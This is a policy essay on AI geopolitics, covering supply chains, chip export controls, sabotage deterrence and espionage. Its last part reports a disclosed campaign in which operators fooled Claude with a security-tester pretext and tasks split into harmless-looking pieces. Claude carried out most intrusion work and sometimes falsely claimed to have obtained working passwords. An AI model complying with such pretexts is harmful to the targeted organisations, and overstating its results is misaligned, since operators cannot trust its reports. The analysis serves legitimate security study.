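The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and shipping mostly stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. In mid-November, International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Latest* reported that tankers were still hitting mines and that no agreement to end the conflict was in sight. The war has tested how AI supply chains cope with a shock, though a milder one than a blockade of Taiwan would be.

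Before the war, about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas passed through the Strait of Hormuz. Qatar exported 18 cargoes in the first six months of the war, down from 509 in the same months a year earlier, according to Business Today's *LNG traffic through Hormuz returns, but remains 80% below pre war levels*. Taiwan gets 30 to 40 percent of its electricity from gas, so the drop in exports could have threatened its chip factories.

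Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) explains why higher energy prices alone were unlikely to stop TSMC's chip production. TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 8 percent of Taiwan's consumption. At the average industrial price, that would have cost about $3 billion, less than 3 percent of the company's revenue. Epoch calculates that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production, while gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen about 70 percent by April. A shortage would be more dangerous, but Epoch expects that Taiwan would ration other businesses first.

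Helium was a greater worry. Chipmakers use it to cool silicon wafers, and several steps in chipmaking have no practical substitute for it. Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply. Taiwan bought nearly 88 percent of its imports of helium and similar gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

Analysts disagreed about how serious the helium disruption was. In April, Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) reported no immediate threat. By June, Kara (2026), in *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility*, warned that East Asian factories had nearly used up their emergency stocks and would have to ration. China then temporarily banned helium exports, which tightened the market further. In October, CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*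 reported that spot prices had tripled and that US exports were up 70 percent since the war began. It described Asian companies seeking supplies from the United States but did not report factory closures. Epoch's prediction that AI chipmakers would outbid other users therefore looks right so far, though damage to the Qatari plant may take at least three years to repair.

On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026) and expected a prolonged recovery (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Banking, payment and delivery services failed. Later that month, drone activity caused another disruption in Bahrain, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026).

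These were ordinary cloud facilities, not AI data centres. But Iran's Revolutionary Guard also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a much larger site under construction for OpenAI. Epoch AI doubts that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres, and thinks a loss of Gulf investment could matter more. That investment comes to tens of billions of dollars a year, but the industry's capital spending may soon pass $1 trillion. Epoch concluded in April that the war would not greatly harm AI unless it escalated dramatically.

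Chipmakers survived the Gulf shock because they could pay more for gas and helium from elsewhere, which is little reassurance about a disruption to chip supplies from Taiwan. Chatham House points out that companies cannot easily stockpile or replace advanced chips, and that changing suppliers can mean redesigning and recertifying software.

### How crises end unrelated talks

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 August 2022. Three days later, China cancelled three sets of military talks with the US and suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, crime and migration, although none of these subjects had caused the dispute.

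China suspended climate talks and cancelled military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. The climate talks resumed about three months later, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Bali, but the presidents did not agree to restore the military talks until November 2023. Defence officials then held their regular policy talks in January 2024, and the regional commanders spoke in September 2024, 25 months after the visit. In February 2023, while the military talks were still cut off, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the kind of incident those talks are meant to handle. The Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers that day, and China declined.

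In July 2024, China suspended talks on arms control and nuclear proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023, and they held no more before Biden left office in January 2025. In August 2025, China was still rejecting President Trump's proposal for nuclear talks that would include Russia. Biden and Xi had nonetheless agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so leaders can evidently make a statement of principle without such talks. It is harder to see how they could work out the details without them, such as what would count as human control and how either side would check it.

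China seems to suspend talks when it thinks Washington wants them more than Beijing does. If that is right, AI safety talks are at risk whenever the United States seems to want them more, though less so if Beijing fears AI accidents for its own reasons. Washington also suspends or postpones talks as punishment. It broke off its nuclear stability dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and it postponed Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing after a Chinese balloon flew over the United States. There are too few cases to estimate how often a crisis will end talks, but enough to make relying on any single channel unwise.

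The war in Ukraine kept Russia out of several AI forums. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with members beyond the European Union, expelled Russia in March 2022, so Russia had no part in drafting the AI treaty that the Council opened for signature in 2024. The Netherlands did not invite Russia to the first international summit on military AI in February 2023. Britain also left Russia out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, though China attended.

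Losing Russia's cooperation matters less for frontier AI than losing China's would, because Russia has no developer near the frontier. The loss is more serious for military AI, because Russia is using military AI systems in a large war. The United Nations is now the main place where other governments can discuss these systems with Russia.

### How war increases demand for military AI

In Ukraine, the pressure to use AI comes largely from electronic jamming. Most small attack drones need a radio link to a pilot, and both armies jam it. Software that locks on to a target and steers the last part of the flight lets a drone hit the target even after the link fails. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reports that autonomous navigation can raise the success rate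 from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. With gains that large, an army short of soldiers will not spend years testing the software before using it.

War also produces training data that nobody can get in peacetime. Reuters reported in December 2024 that one Ukrainian system, OCHI, had collected two million hours of drone footage since 2022. Developers can use the footage to teach software to recognise tanks or judge which weapons work. Bondar found that humans still made the decisions to attack, and that fully autonomous warfare had not arrived. But militaries have an incentive to move towards it, because a drone that needs its pilot becomes less useful each time an enemy improves its jamming.

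The war in Gaza shows how hard it is for outsiders to learn what a military AI system does. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published a report by the journalist Yuval Abraham in which six Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without access to the system or its records.

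American forces have been similarly reticent in the war with Iran. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, and that the military did not disclose whether the drone strikes had affected its operations. An admission would tell Iran which attacks had worked, but silence would also hide an AI failure from other governments and developers who might have learned from it.

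Countries at war are also unlikely to accept new limits on weapons. In November 2023, a UN committee approved a resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons by 164 votes to five. Russia voted against it and Israel abstained. Both governments had doubts about such rules before their current wars, so the votes alone do not prove that fighting changed their positions. There is clearer evidence from the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had all joined it, but in 2025, with Russia at war nearby, all five moved to leave.

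War can also prompt governments to write rules. The United States launched a declaration on responsible military use of AI in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. But the declaration is voluntary and bans no weapons. Countries that endorse it agree to test their military AI systems and keep people accountable for them, which a government at war can accept without giving anything up.

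The evidence from drones applies only loosely to frontier AI. A program that guides a drone to a lorry is small and does one job, while frontier models are more likely to be used to sort intelligence, write code or help plan operations. If governments come to depend on frontier models for that work, they will have the same reasons for secrecy as they do with drones. A company may also find it harder to delay a model for safety testing if its most important customer is an army.

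### Why AI progress could start a war

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives one reason a state might attack a rival that is growing stronger. The rival could promise to treat the weakening state well later, which would leave both better off than a war. But nothing would hold the rival to that promise once it was strong, so the weakening state may prefer to fight now.

For example, suppose two states are evenly matched, everything they dispute is worth 1 in total, and one is close to building an AI that would let it dominate. The state that is behind can expect half of the total now, but only 0.1 if its rival succeeds. Attacking now would stop the project and preserve its half, but it would lose 0.2 in the war, leaving it with 0.3.

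Let q be its estimate of the chance that the rival will succeed. Waiting is then worth

0.5(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.5 − 0.4q.

The weaker state does better by attacking when this value is below 0.3, which happens when q is above one-half. If the war would reduce the state's payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.2, it would attack only when q was above three-quarters. The numbers are invented, but the decision depends on what the weaker state believes about its rival's project, not on how advanced the project really is. Exaggerated claims of progress could therefore provoke an attack as well as speed up a race.

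The example also assumes that an attack would work. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, before it was running. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that the raid led Iraq's leaders to start a secret and much more determined weapons programme. An attack on an AI project could likewise lead a government to pursue the work in secret and with more determination. It could destroy buildings and chips, but the researchers would still know how to build the system, and copies of the weights might survive elsewhere.

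### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose that states deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

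*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states have a reason to stop a rival's attempt to build superintelligence however it turns out. If the developers lose control of the AI, everyone is in danger. If they keep control, their government may be able to dominate all the others. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a form of deterrence already exists, because AI projects are easy to damage. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack power supplies or cooling, and bomb the data centre only if all else failed.

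The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. The threat in MAIM is much smaller, because a state that goes too far in developing AI would lose its AI project rather than its cities. This makes the threat easier to believe but also less frightening.

For the scheme to work, states must notice a dangerous project in time and be able to disable it. They must also agree on which projects are dangerous, so that nobody attacks a data centre serving ordinary customers. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make clear how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough to be reassured.

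In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold disputes the assumption that governments would notice a rival nearing superintelligence. Spies and satellites can count data centres, but an advance in algorithms has no visible sign, and DeepSeek's success surprised many people who had been watching its supply of chips. A government could therefore miss a real threat or attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a serious attempt at superintelligence would need enormous facilities and a large staff, which intelligence agencies could find and penetrate. Their argument is persuasive about whether a project exists but less so about timing, since outsiders would struggle to tell when a data centre had switched from answering customers' questions to designing the next model.

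The threshold for sabotage is also unclear. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns most about the point at which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and each generation quickly builds a better one. Companies are likely to approach that point gradually, with people doing a little less of the work each month. A government that waited for certainty might act too late, but acting earlier would risk attacking a normal business. Defenders of MAIM reply that nuclear deterrence has also worked with unclear thresholds, and that rivals could negotiate clearer ones. However, nuclear powers were trying to deter an unmistakable event, the use of a weapon, and AI research has no event that is as easy to identify.

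Sabotage also risks escalation, because bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an act of war against a nuclear power. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to start with cyberattacks, which cause less damage and are easier to deny. But Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that limited sabotage would do more than delay a determined state. If they are right, a government has to choose between an attack too weak to stop its rival and one strong enough to start a war. The best reply from the doctrine's defenders is that rivals would have a motive for sabotage even without a doctrine, and that stating the rules in advance makes a misunderstanding less likely.

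Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres support the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that data centres are hard to protect. They are weak evidence about escalation, because Iran was already at war and hit sites in countries weaker than its main enemies. A government that expected similar attacks could move its chips underground or spread them over many smaller sites. Its rivals would then find it harder to see what it was building, and would have more reason to fear that it was dangerous.

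## How controls on chips and models affect safety cooperation

Export controls are a less violent way to hold back a rival's AI than sabotage. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, at first mainly to limit its military power and increasingly to limit its AI models. A longer lead could give American developers more time to work on safety, but the controls also anger the Chinese government, whose cooperation on safety matters most.

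### How a chip control works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the rules. It rates chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, about the same as Nvidia's H100.

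Anyone selling a powerful enough chip must check where it is going and who will receive it. Until November 2026, sellers needed a licence to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply a company anywhere in the world if its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

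The rules also bind foreign companies whose products depend on American technology. The German company Bosch shipped about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and car software to Huawei without a licence. In June 2026 it agreed to pay a $36 million penalty, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security presumes it will refuse licences for some sales and decides on others case by case. In January 2026 it moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review for Chinese buyers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, this policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, and the US government takes a 25 percent fee. The seller must show that the exports will not reduce supply to American customers, the buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in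 the United States must test the chips. The bureau's rule also requires applicants to list any remote users from China and several other countries.

### How American policy has changed since 2022

The early rules became steadily stricter. The first, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips and computers containing them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). The bureau tightened the controls in October 2023 to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips, and revised them again in December 2024.

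In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into three tiers to control chip exports worldwide, and it also covered the weights of certain closed models. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and argued that it would waste America's technological advantage, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

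The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It then tightened some controls and loosened others. In August 2025 it ended the right of some foreign chipmakers to bring American equipment into their Chinese factories without a licence, but in December it announced the H200 sales. In July 2026 it let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there receive AI chips without a licence. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude from these changes that American controls are negotiable, but also that a concession might not last.

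### How companies get round the controls

A smuggler can buy chips through a company in a country to which they can be exported without a licence, then send them on to China. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, used a similar route in 2021 and 2022. It shipped machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a blacklisted Chinese company without the required licence.

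Some Chinese companies could buy chips without smugglers, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* attributes this to the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. About a year later, the Commerce Department issued guidance stating that the licence requirement also applied to these subsidiaries, but it did not require data centres to stop using the chips they already had. One report estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips were bought through subsidiaries, but nobody has published a reliable count.

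Other Chinese companies rented chips. A developer can send its data and code to a foreign data centre, train a model there and download the weights without any chip entering China. The October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not expressly mention rented computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose among the leading importers of AI chips.

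In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of the new capacity served ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

### What enforcement needs

Penalties alone are a poor remedy because they come years after the violations. Applied Materials paid $252 million in February 2026, more than three years after its last violation. The design-software company Cadence paid $95 million in July 2025 for sales that ended in 2020, including some to a Chinese military university that bought under another name. Leads in frontier AI have lasted only months, so a fine that comes years later can discourage other companies from similar violations but cannot restore a lost lead.

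To prevent a sale, a supplier has to know who its customer's customers are, and it needs help from the countries that host the data centres. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Another approach is to build checks into the chips, for example to show each chip's location. Congress has considered a Chip Security Act that would require such features. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main American trade group, objected in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that the technology was untested and might not be feasible, and that rushing it could damage trust in American chips.

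Enforcement also requires agencies to agree on which companies to restrict. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) reports that the Treasury and other agencies wanted to put Megaspeed, which they suspected of smuggling, on a restricted list. Senator Maria Cantwell demanded to know why the Commerce Department had not acted after a classified warning in May 2026.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

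The Commerce Department moved against rented chips on 16 November 2026. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives its aim as preventing companies from "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced "super intelligence" models. Super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The rule took effect on 19 November and has these main parts:

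- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Suppliers need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the required reports are made.
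- Chip factories and packaging plants have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip made for an unapproved designer is not a controlled AI chip.
- The AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody had enforced, is formally withdrawn.

The first requirement applies above 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Published estimates put this at about 750 H100s or H200s, or about 330 of the more powerful recent chips. Companies that use the chips only to recommend products or posts are exempt, so the rule targets AI development more than Chinese internet business in general.

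A data centre that already serves Chinese companies above the limit has 90 days to get a licence. One that starts serving them above the limit later also needs a licence, even if its chips arrived years ago. The bureau will consider licence applications case by case. If a data centre refuses to give a supplier information about its customers, the bureau will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

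The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work, so a Chinese company might be able to avoid it by renting less than the limit from each of several unconnected centres. This would be awkward for training a large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results, but it could work well for serving a finished model to customers. The bureau can respond by telling a supplier that a particular shipment needs a licence.

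The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls. The bureau had also supported a bill, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, to give it authority to control such rentals. It now holds that the 2023 rule already covered rented chips, which could surprise companies that relied on its earlier advice.

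### China's response and its rare-earth leverage

China objected the next day. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked to settle the dispute through talks. The rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, the same month that a trade truce between the two countries is due to expire.

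China's strongest means of retaliation is its control over rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, electronics and weapons. China refines most of the world's supply. On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its blacklist to cover any company at least half owned by companies already on it. Ten days later, China announced restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets.

President Trump and President Xi then met in South Korea, and China suspended its restrictions. The United States suspended its blacklist extension, known as the Affiliates Rule, for a year from 10 November, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). The order of events suggests that China's threat worked, although the leaders were also negotiating over tariffs. The bureau has since extended the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three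 Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026), so Washington kept this concession while adding the new rule on data centres.

Beijing can retaliate against new chip controls by restricting rare earth exports, but each time it does, it loses some leverage because other countries have more reason to find new suppliers. On 17 November, Trump was promoting deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce dependence on any single supplier of critical minerals. American chip controls also weaken US leverage, because they give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei.

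### Restrictions on models

Chip controls do little to stop distillation, which takes far fewer chips than developing the same abilities from scratch. US officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it.

The two sides also disagree about whether distillation is legitimate. American companies usually forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, so they see distillation as taking their work. But training one model on another's answers is also a common and legitimate way for developers to make smaller versions of their own systems. Companies cannot always tell from the questions sent to a model whether a customer is distilling it, because a distiller can look like a large business customer, particularly if it spreads its requests over many accounts.

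ChinaTalk estimated how much further behind China would be if it did not follow American work. The estimate combines distillation with copied methods, published research and theft, so it does not separate out the effect of distillation. If that effect is large, a tighter chip rule will protect the American lead less than its supporters expect.

Companies can respond by checking who their customers are and blocking suspicious accounts, or by denying foreigners access to a model. In June 2026, Anthropic reportedly suspended foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models. A restriction based on nationality is simple to describe, but it shuts out British safety researchers along with Chinese competitors, and someone seeking to distill the model could still try to gain access through a US citizen.

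Such restrictions also make it harder for other countries to judge how dangerous a frontier model is. AISI could compare Kimi K3 with leading American models because it had tested both. A government without that access has to rely on what the developer or an ally reports, and it is unlikely to trust either if it already suspects American motives.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November rule removed the US export control on closed model weights along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. Since nobody had enforced that control, little changed in practice. But the rule leaves the US government regulating access to chips in great detail while relying more on companies to protect the models trained on them.

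### Whether controls make AI safer

The argument that controls help safety is that if they maintain the United States' lead over China in compute and model performance, American developers can delay a release for more testing without immediately losing first place.

It is hard to say how much of the gap the controls explain. Chinese AI companies have much less revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic and would probably have bought fewer chips anyway. They have also had access to American chips abroad for most of this period. The delay in GLM releases after the November rule is more direct evidence that access to rented chips matters. However, it concerns only one developer, and a late release may not mean a lasting loss of ability.

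The larger problem is that an American company can use the time a lead gives it to get further ahead of its American competitors instead of testing its models. The White House Accord does not require companies to slow down. The people Qian asked in Washington could not say how large a lead would be enough. The safety case for controls would be stronger if Washington tied the controls to precautions at home.

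Controls may also give the United States something to bargain with. The 2025 exchange supports this, because China suspended its rare-earth restrictions when the United States suspended one of its own controls. But the exchange only restored trade that had existed a few weeks earlier, and neither suspension made AI models safer.

The case against controls begins with how China interprets them. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the scholar Chen Hong describes the November rule as part of a policy of "technological containment" driven by American domestic politics. Global Times is a state newspaper, and officials have reason to exaggerate their anger before a negotiation. But Rush Doshi, who advised President Biden on China, also gave a domestic explanation. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*,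 he attributed the rule to the controversy over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned days earlier.

If Chinese leaders believe that the United States wants to hold back their whole economy, they will probably suspect the same motive behind a proposal to limit dangerous models. In the race model, the leader's safety depends on its lead divided by the enmity between the rivals, so a control that doubled both would leave safety unchanged. Nobody has measured how controls affect either one in the real world, so the model cannot show whether controls improve safety overall, but it does show why the length of the lead is not enough to judge them.

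Controls can also speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. DeepSeek's move to Huawei hardware fits this argument, and a Chinese company that has rewritten its software for Huawei has less reason to return to Nvidia. However, Beijing wanted self-sufficiency in chips long before October 2022, and would probably have pursued it even under looser controls. The controls seem to make the effort more urgent and increase the number of Chinese customers willing to put up with weaker chips while the domestic industry improves.

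Scarcer compute may make Chinese models less safe in a more direct way. A developer short of chips has to choose between serving customers, training its next model and testing its current one. Testing brings in no money, so it is an obvious thing to cut.

Finally, disputes over chips can draw attention away from safety. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation used the first AI talks between the two governments to complain about American restrictions. In November 2026, the new rule came days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, where officials also expected to hold their first AI dialogue on safety. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* warned that the chip dispute might affect that dialogue. China asked for talks instead of cancelling them, which is mildly encouraging given that it suspended military and climate talks in 2022.

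On this evidence, controls probably preserve some of the American lead, and they clearly make diplomacy harder. Whether they make AI safer overall depends mostly on how the United States uses the time this lead gives it, and so far it has made few commitments about that.

### Trading chips for safety

One proposal is for the United States to loosen some chip controls in exchange for safety commitments from China, such as testing its strongest models for dangerous abilities before publishing their weights. In stag-hunt terms, the chips would make cooperation more valuable to China, and the commitments would make it less risky for the United States.

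American officials already attach conditions to chip sales. A Chinese company that wants H200s must screen its customers and disclose certain remote users. These conditions address diversion, security and American supply. None requires the buyer to test AI models for dangerous abilities, though Washington could in principle add that requirement to a licence. Nvidia objected to the 2025 rule because of its effects on innovation and competition, so the company's argument for selling more chips does not support offering them in exchange for safety testing.

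The most serious problem with supplying chips to China in exchange for a promise about testing is that China could abandon the promise in a day, while the United States could not recover chips already installed in Chinese data centres. American inspectors could count delivered chips but would find it much harder to tell whether a laboratory had tested a model honestly. More chips would also shorten the American lead that is supposed to leave time for caution.

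Trading chips for safety commitments could also lead China to treat safety as a favour to the United States. China needs protection from AI accidents and from criminals using AI, whether or not it can buy American chips. If it can get chips by promising precautions, it has a reason to withhold precautions it might otherwise have taken, and to suspend them whenever Washington tightens another rule. This would fit its habit of suspending talks that it thinks matter more to the United States than to China.

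Rented compute would avoid part of the problem. Under the November rule, the bureau can license a data centre abroad to serve a Chinese company, and could make the licence depend on agreed safety tests. If the company broke the agreement, the data centre could cut off its access, which would be hard to do with a chip in Beijing. The data centre would also have a record of how much computing power the company used. But Chinese leaders would be wary of relying on a supply that Washington could stop at any time, and a company could use the rented chips while building up its own stock of Huawei chips.

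A small exchange of this kind could be worth trying, since either government could end it without losing much. Loosening controls broadly in return for general promises looks much less attractive, because the United States would give up most of its leverage before it learned whether China had kept its promises.

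## How authoritarian governments could use AI advances for espionage

The United States restricts chip sales partly to slow China's work on frontier models, but Chinese spies do not have to wait for a Chinese frontier model. An intelligence service can get AI in three ways:

- It can use a foreign company's model over the internet, under a false identity. The company can see what the spies ask for and cut them off.
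- It can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. No company can watch or stop it there, but defenders can download the same model.
- It can use a domestic advance that nobody else has. Defenders abroad would not know what the model could do and could not test their own systems with it.

Companies have repeatedly caught state-linked groups using foreign models. The evidence on open-weight models is newer, and it is less complete because investigators can often identify an attack tool but not the model connected to it. Espionage using a secret domestic advance is still a projection, with no publicly known case. News reports about "Chinese AI hacking" often don't distinguish between these situations, and many describe Chinese hackers using American models.

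### Where AI changes espionage

Spies look for software flaws that will let them into a system. The most valuable are zero-days, which the maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Finding one usually takes a skilled researcher a long time, but AI agents can read code and test ideas around the clock. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search network equipment for flaws and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product by testing them in its laboratory.

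AI also lets a few people run many intrusions at once. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to many attacks in which hackers used AI agents, some of them on federal agencies. According to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the hackers use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as before, but they work faster and attack more organisations.

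Cheaper attacks make previously marginal targets worthwhile. Suppose a small supplier's files are worth $50,000 to an intelligence service, and an attack has a 10 percent chance of success. The expected gain is $5,000, so the service won't attack if a team of hackers costs $20,000, but it will if AI agents can do the job for $500. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic draws the same conclusion from its cases.

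Spies often steal more than their analysts can read. An AI model can translate the material, sort it and pick out what matters. One Russian group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI has removed much of the labour from espionage, but people still choose the targets and review the results.

### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group the company calls GTG-1002. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the group using Claude Code, its AI programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of these organisations.

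The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for security firms running legitimate tests. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped networks, found weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted data, while the operators approved the main steps, such as breaking in and taking data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person worked for two to ten minutes.

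Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but people made the most consequential decisions. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it reported. Anthropic considers this need for checking an obstacle to fully automated attacks.

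Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese government sponsored the group. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reported that independent agencies had not confirmed this, and that the Chinese embassy called it "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's openness but asked how it had identified the attackers and which organisations they had attacked. Anthropic's report answers neither question and leaves out technical traces, such as server addresses, that other investigators could use to check its account.

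Anthropic sells AI to cyber defenders, so it gains if people think they need AI to defend themselves. But its disclosure of the hacking campaign showed that hackers had fooled its model, which makes it unlikely that the company invented the campaign. The weakest part of its account is the link to the Chinese state, because outsiders can't verify it. The Associated Press, in The Independent's *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China*, called the operation modest in scope.

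GTG-1002 used Claude, an American model, although Anthropic does not allow access from China. If Anthropic is right about the sponsor, a Chinese state group preferred Claude to the free models available in China. The campaign therefore shows what spies can do with a rival country's AI, but it is poor evidence of what Chinese AI can do. Using Claude also exposed the group to Anthropic, which spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts and warned the victims. Anthropic could not have done this if the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers.

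### State-linked cases reported in 2026

Google's reports from early 2026 describe simpler uses of AI, mostly from the last months of 2025. The Iranian government-backed group APT42 used AI to search for official email addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. The North Korea-linked group UNC2970 used Google's Gemini to gather intelligence on its targets, as Security Affairs' *Google* reported. Google had not yet seen any state group gain a breakthrough capability, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a shift to industrial-scale use of AI.

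The most detailed Russian case involves a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and spent several days working out how a stolen drone vision system was designed. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

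GTG-20006 used Claude at every stage. When security software detected one of the group's malicious programs, AI agents altered the program until the software no longer recognised it. Defenders have long relied on detection to make attackers spend time and money on new tools. If attackers can replace their tools automatically, they will spend much less of both.

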